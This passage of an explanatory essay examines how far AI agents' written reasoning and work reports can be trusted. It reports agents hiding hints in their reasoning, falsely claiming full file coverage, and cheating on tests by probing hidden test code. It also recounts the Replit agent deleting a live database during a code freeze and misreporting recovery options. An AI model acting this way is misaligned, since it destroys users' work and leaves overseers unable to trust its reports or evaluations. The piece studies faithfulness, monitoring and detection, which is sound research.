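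The experimenter first gives the model a multiple-choice question and records its answer. The experimenter then asks again with a hint that points to a different option, such as a statement that a Stanford professor favours B. Another hint puts B in a made-up answer key. If the model switches to B, the hint has presumably influenced it, and the experimenter checks whether the written reasoning acknowledges this. The measure is

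Faithfulness rate = switches where the reasoning acknowledges the hint ÷ all switches to the hinted answer

In tests with six kinds of hint, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint in 25% of the cases where it used one, and DeepSeek-R1 did so in 39%. Reasoning that left out the hint was typically longer than reasoning that mentioned it, so length doesn't show that an explanation is complete. Anthropic also used reinforcement learning to make models rely on hints more often, and these models mentioned the hints less than 2% of the time.

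A doctor who asked such a model about a patient might read a sensible paragraph recommending drug B. She wouldn't know that the model had chosen B because a colleague's note mentioned it, or that without the note it would have written an equally sensible paragraph recommending drug C.

Young's results are less alarming. He tested 12 models that anyone can download, using 498 questions, and found 10,276 cases in which a hint had changed the answer. The reasoning acknowledged the hint in 69.7% of them, ranging from 39.7% to 89.9% across models. DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8%, almost twice Anthropic's figure. To explain the difference, Young suggests that his hints were more explicit, that the model may have changed since, and that his judge (another language model) applied a looser standard.

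A single percentage for how faithful a model's reasoning is means little without the scoring rule, because the rule can change the result a lot. Young also scored the same cases by searching for key phrases first and asking a panel of models about the rest, which raised the overall faithfulness rate to 82.6%. For hints about the professor's opinion, the rate rose from 53.9% to 97.3%. The phrase search counts any mention of what the professor believed, even if the model doesn't admit to relying on it.

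Acknowledgement also varied with the kind of hint. Models' reasoning acknowledged the hint in 79.4% of cases when it came from unauthorised access to the answer key, but in only 35.5% when it was an answer the model had supposedly given before. The reasoning therefore least often acknowledged ordinary pressure to be consistent, which is probably more common in everyday use than the hint that looked most like cheating.

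Most users read the answer and not the reasoning behind it. In a rougher count based on keywords, the hint appeared in about 87.5% of the reasoning texts but only 28.6% of the final answers. For OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93% and zero. Young's term for this, "suppression", seems too strong, because the models only had to pick an option and a short answer leaves many things out. Still, a user who saw only the answers would have missed most of the evidence in the reasoning.

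### Incomplete reasoning that still helps

Zaman and Srivastava (2025) object in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* that leaving out a hint makes an account incomplete but not necessarily unfaithful. A model's computation involves far more than a few sentences can describe, so every account omits something.

Researchers tested mainly small models. They took reasoning that had failed the hint test because it never mentioned the hint, replaced it with three dots, and checked whether the model's answer changed. In many settings the answer changed more than 20% of the time, so the written reasoning had contributed to those answers despite omitting the hint.

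The models also answered each question many times. For one model, the chance that at least one of 16 attempts mentioned the professor hint was close to 90%. That could happen if each attempt had only about a 13% chance of mentioning it (1 − 0.866¹⁶ = 0.90), and users normally see only one explanation. When the hint was a made-up answer key or a visual marker, extra attempts hardly raised the chance of a mention.

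*CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite "Unfaithfulness"* (2025), from METR, an organisation that tests AI models independently of their developers, offers a more practical defence of written reasoning. It treats the chain of thought as a scratchpad. A model doesn't need a scratchpad to copy an answer from a professor, so there is little reason to expect it to mention doing so. But if a clue takes several steps to work out, the model has to write those steps down.

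METR gave models mathematics problems they couldn't solve, along with clues of varying difficulty. One clue was an email exchange containing a brainteaser and an instruction to add 4 to its solution. METR examined 21,272 runs in which the clue was too hard to use without written reasoning. It found only three in which the model plausibly neither showed the steps nor mentioned the clue.

METR also built a detector, a language model that read the tested model's reasoning and judged whether the tested model had used a clue. It caught 99.3% of the runs with a clue and wrongly flagged 3.8% of those without. It did almost as well with the simple clues, even though the models often didn't acknowledge them in their reasoning. But if only one run in 100 involved a clue, about four flags in five would be false alarms. The unusual prompt METR wrote to make the models use the clues reliably may also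 have made them mention the clues more often.

This suggests that the booking agent's written reasoning would probably reveal an elaborate plan, such as opening a credit card account to get a discount. It might not reveal a slight preference for flights that pay a commission, because the agent could act on that preference without reasoning through any steps.

Models also give unfaithful reasoning when no hints are planted. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) studied ordinary questions and found models that gave the same answer to contradictory ones, with different arguments each time. For example, a model might answer "yes" when asked whether one river is longer than another, and "yes" again when the rivers are swapped. Models trained to reason at length did better but were still not entirely faithful. Written reasoning may also become less informative than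 it was in these tests. OpenAI reported in September 2026 that its new GPT-6 Astra showed a substantial decrease in monitorability, according to The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*.

### Reports of work that the agent didn't do

A user who doesn't care how an agent reached its answer still needs to know whether it did the job. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 models on five file-review tasks, such as checking a billing program for security problems. Every file was available, and together the files fitted within the amount of text each model can process at once. The instructions asked the agents to report how they had scoped their review.

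Smyth and colleagues checked each run's log to see which files the agent had opened. They counted a file as covered if the agent had seen even one line found only in that file. By this lenient standard, agents still missed at least one file in 67.9% of 1,140 runs. A language model then compared each report with the log's list of files. The table gives the overall results and those of three models.

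| Model | Covered every file | Disclosed the gap | Left the gap out | Falsely claimed full coverage | Misleading share of incomplete reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 39% | 25% | 0% | 36% | 59% |
| Grok-4.6 | 18% | 20% | 54% | 8% | 76% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 41% | 3% | 22% | 34% | 95% |
| All 12 models | 32% | 13% | 19% | 36% | 80% |

Grok-4.6 usually said nothing about the files it had skipped, and a reader of its report would probably assume that it had read them. A count of false statements doesn't include these omissions, so that count alone would make Grok-4.6 look like the most honest of the three.

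Across all the models, 366 reviews covered every file and 409 others falsely claimed to. If all 366 complete reviews also made the claim, it was true in 47% of cases (366 of 775), so in these tasks a claim of full coverage was true at most 47% of the time. The false claims mattered, because agents that made them missed planted defects at about 1.8 times the rate of agents that had covered every file.

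This fault may be more common in long file reviews, but it also appears in ordinary use. In *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, Yang, He and colleagues (2026) randomly sampled 435 reports from real conversations between developers and coding agents, and found at least one unfaithful claim in 162 of them (37%). They counted claims that the agent's records didn't support as well as claims that the records contradicted, so some of the unfaithful claims may have been true by luck.

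In one conversation, a developer said that a program's database tables were missing. The agent changed the code and wrote that the change "ensures tables exist". The developer restarted the program and got the same errors, because the agent's new routine discarded every instruction it was supposed to run. The agent had edited the code, so a record of its edits would have supported its claim, and the failure showed only when the program was run.

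Yang and colleagues also examined cases in which a user challenged a claim and the agent conceded. Resolving these cases took an average of 4.3 further messages from the user and about 13 minutes of the agent's working time. These averages exclude false claims that nobody noticed, which may have caused more trouble.

Developers acknowledge the problem in their system cards. Smyth and colleagues note that Anthropic's cards for its Claude 5 models include a measure of false completion claims, and that OpenAI's card for GPT-5.6 lists overclaiming success among the misaligned behaviours found in coding work. Anthropic also warns that Claude Opus 5 can pass on claims from subagents, the helper agents it delegates work to, without verifying them, so a user may receive a confident report about work that Opus 5 neither did nor checked.

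### The Replit database

In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, who runs SaaStr, an online community for software entrepreneurs, was building an application with an agent from the company Replit. The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user's production database* (2025) reported that he had told the agent not to change any code without permission. During a code freeze, when nobody was supposed to change anything, the agent deleted his live database, which held thousands of entries, according to Tom's Hardware.

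The agent then wrongly told Lemkin that a rollback couldn't restore the data. Fortune (2025) reported that he recovered the data manually, and that he thought the agent had either made up its answer or not known about the recovery options. Either way, a user who believed the agent might have given up on data he could have saved.

When Lemkin pressed the agent, it wrote that it had "panicked" and had run commands without permission. Many news reports repeated the claim of panic as an explanation, but there is no more reason to believe it than the agent's claim about the rollback. The agent had learned from human writing, in which people who do something disastrous often say that they panicked. The deletion is much better established, because Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, confirmed it.

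SFist (2025) reported that Masad offered Lemkin a refund and called the deletion unacceptable. Replit separated development databases from live ones, improved its rollback system and, according to Fortune, added a mode in which the agent can plan but not act. None of these changes requires the agent to describe itself accurately, so the separation would protect a user's data even if the agent's next apology were also unreliable.

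### Three scores for one model

An agent can also pass a test without doing the task. Suppose a program has to sort a million records, and the test checks five of them. An agent that discovers which five could write a program that handles only those, then truthfully report that the program passes the test.

METR (2025) found that models cheated on tasks even though they were aware that users wouldn't want them to. It concluded that the models weren't simply confused about what the tasks required.

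In June 2026, METR (2026) could not reliably measure the ability of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol because the model cheated. METR summarises a model's ability as a "50% time horizon", which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. METR detected more cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had tested with the same agent software. In one task, the model hid code in its trial submissions to find out what the secret tests contained. In another, it extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer.

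The model's time horizon depends on how METR scores these attempts:

| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Counts as failure (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Excluded from the data | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Counts as success | Over 270 hours | Beyond the reliable range |

The highest estimate is nearly seven full-time working weeks, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it*, and the lowest is less than two working days. METR considers none of the three estimates robust.

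For example, suppose an agent attempts 20 tasks, solves 10 properly, passes four by cheating and fails six. Its success rate is 50% if cheating counts as failure, 70% if it counts as success, and 10 out of 16, or about 63%, if the tester excludes the four cheating attempts. All three figures are correct, but a customer who wants working software needs the first. Excluding the cheating attempts tends to inflate the agent's success rate if it cheats mostly on tasks it can't solve.

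A manufacturer that advertised "70% of tasks completed" would be reporting its test result accurately but misleading most of its customers. Makers who publish an agent's success rate should therefore also publish what counted as success and how often the agent broke the rules of the test.

### Training models to report their own violations

OpenAI has tried to make models more truthful about such behaviour by training them to produce a second output after the main answer. *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) calls this output a confession. The confession lists the instructions the answer should have followed, assesses whether the answer followed each one, and names any uncertainties.

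During training, the main answer earns reward for qualities such as correctness and helpfulness. A separate model scores the confession only for honesty, and that score never affects the main answer's reward. A model that has cheated therefore loses no reward by admitting it, and it earns reward for an accurate confession.

In one of OpenAI's examples, a user asked for a letter whose sentences alternated between 12 and 18 words. The model wrote the numbers 12 and 18 after its sentences, although the real counts were different. The false counts might have fooled a hurried reader or an automated grader. In its confession, the model reported that it had not met the requirement.

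OpenAI trained a version of GPT-5 Thinking in this way and gave it tests designed to provoke bad behaviour. On average, it broke an instruction and failed to confess in 4.4% of cases. This is a share of all cases, not just those with violations. The model would have failed to confess to about 9% of its violations if it had broken instructions in half of the cases, and to 44% if it had broken them in a tenth.

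The strongest evidence for the method comes from an experiment in which OpenAI deliberately used a grader weak enough for the model to fool. The model learned to fool it, and its main answers got worse while their scores improved. The same grader scored the confessions, yet they became more accurate. OpenAI's explanation is that telling the truth with evidence is usually easier than inventing a consistent story. That may hold for a miscounted letter, but it might be less true of a model with more practice at inventing stories.

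Almost all the missed confessions came from real confusion, such as when an instruction was ambiguous or the model hadn't recognised its mistake. This is reassuring about deception but less so for users, who most need to hear about mistakes the agent hasn't noticed. In OpenAI's experiment, the model also confessed only when a system message requested it, so an ordinary user would see a confession only if the company chose to display it. OpenAI describes the work as a small-scale proof of concept that reveals bad behaviour but doesn't prevent it.

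### Calibrating estimates of success

An agent could give the probability that it has succeeded at a task instead of reporting that the task is done. There is some basis for this, since Young cites Kadavath and colleagues, who found that language models can predict whether they will answer a question correctly. Estimating success is harder for an hour of work with many tools, because the agent has to account for every step that might have gone wrong.

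A developer can correct estimates that are consistently too high. If an agent reports 95% confidence on 100 bookings and only 70 are right, the developer can have the software display 70% instead.

But this correction needs a true count of successes. In the invented case of the 20 tasks, a developer who checked only whether the agent had passed each test would calibrate the agent's estimate to 70%. That figure would match the test results but overstate the share of tasks properly solved by 20 percentage points. Even an honest agent would report the inflated figure, because the developer has taught it to estimate how often it passes tests, not how often it properly solves tasks.

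### Checks by logs, tests and other people

Some claims don't require an estimate. The software that runs an agent can count the files the agent opens and could add a line such as "Opened 31 of 40 files" to the top of the agent's review. This would have exposed all 622 misleading reports in the experiment by Smyth and colleagues. It wouldn't show whether the agent had read each file to the end or understood it, so the other 366 reviews might still have been poor.

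Comparing a whole report with the log takes more judgement. Yang and colleagues built a program called FaithDetector, which uses GPT-6 Astra to pick out the checkable claims in a report and look for evidence in the records of the work. They tested it on 419 reports against their own annotations. It scored 93% on a measure called macro-F1, about 13 points more than the same model did when they simply asked it to find unfaithful claims. For each verdict ("faithful" and "unfaithful"), F1 combines precision, the share of such verdicts that are right, with recall, the share of such reports that the program finds:

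F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

Macro-F1 is the average of the two F1 scores, so the program couldn't have scored well by calling every report faithful.

This is much better than trusting the agent's report, and the program does not need the agent's cooperation. But the program can find only what the records contain. In the case of the missing tables, somebody had to restart the program.

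Tests cover that gap if the agent can't see or change them, but GPT-5.6 Sol sometimes managed to do so. A second model used as a judge can respond to confident closing language instead of the evidence. Yang and colleagues describe a model that was trained to simulate the results of an agent's actions and learned to add assurances of success to its output. The judge gave it higher scores even though its accuracy hadn't improved. Developers who train agents on such scores may be teaching them to overclaim.

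An outside organisation has less reason to flatter the product, but it often depends on the developer for access. METR's post on GPT-5.6 Sol needed approval from OpenAI's communications and legal teams. METR had understood that the teams would check only for confidential material, and it did not change its conclusions. It still warned readers not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight, because OpenAI had the legal right to block conclusions based on non-public information.

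Outside checks are less good at verifying an agent's reasons than its actions. A log can show that the booking agent opened two fares and chose the more expensive one, but not that the 15-euro commission was the reason. To find out, an auditor could repeat the request 100 times with the commission and 100 times without it, as in the hint experiments. If the agent chose the more expensive fare 70 times with the commission and 20 times without, the commission clearly influenced it, whatever reasons it gave.

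The traveller can't run this test because she can't change the commission. An auditor can, but has to suspect the commission first. The agent's written reasoning may be most useful for raising that suspicion. If the commission appears in it even once in 16 attempts, the auditor knows what to vary.
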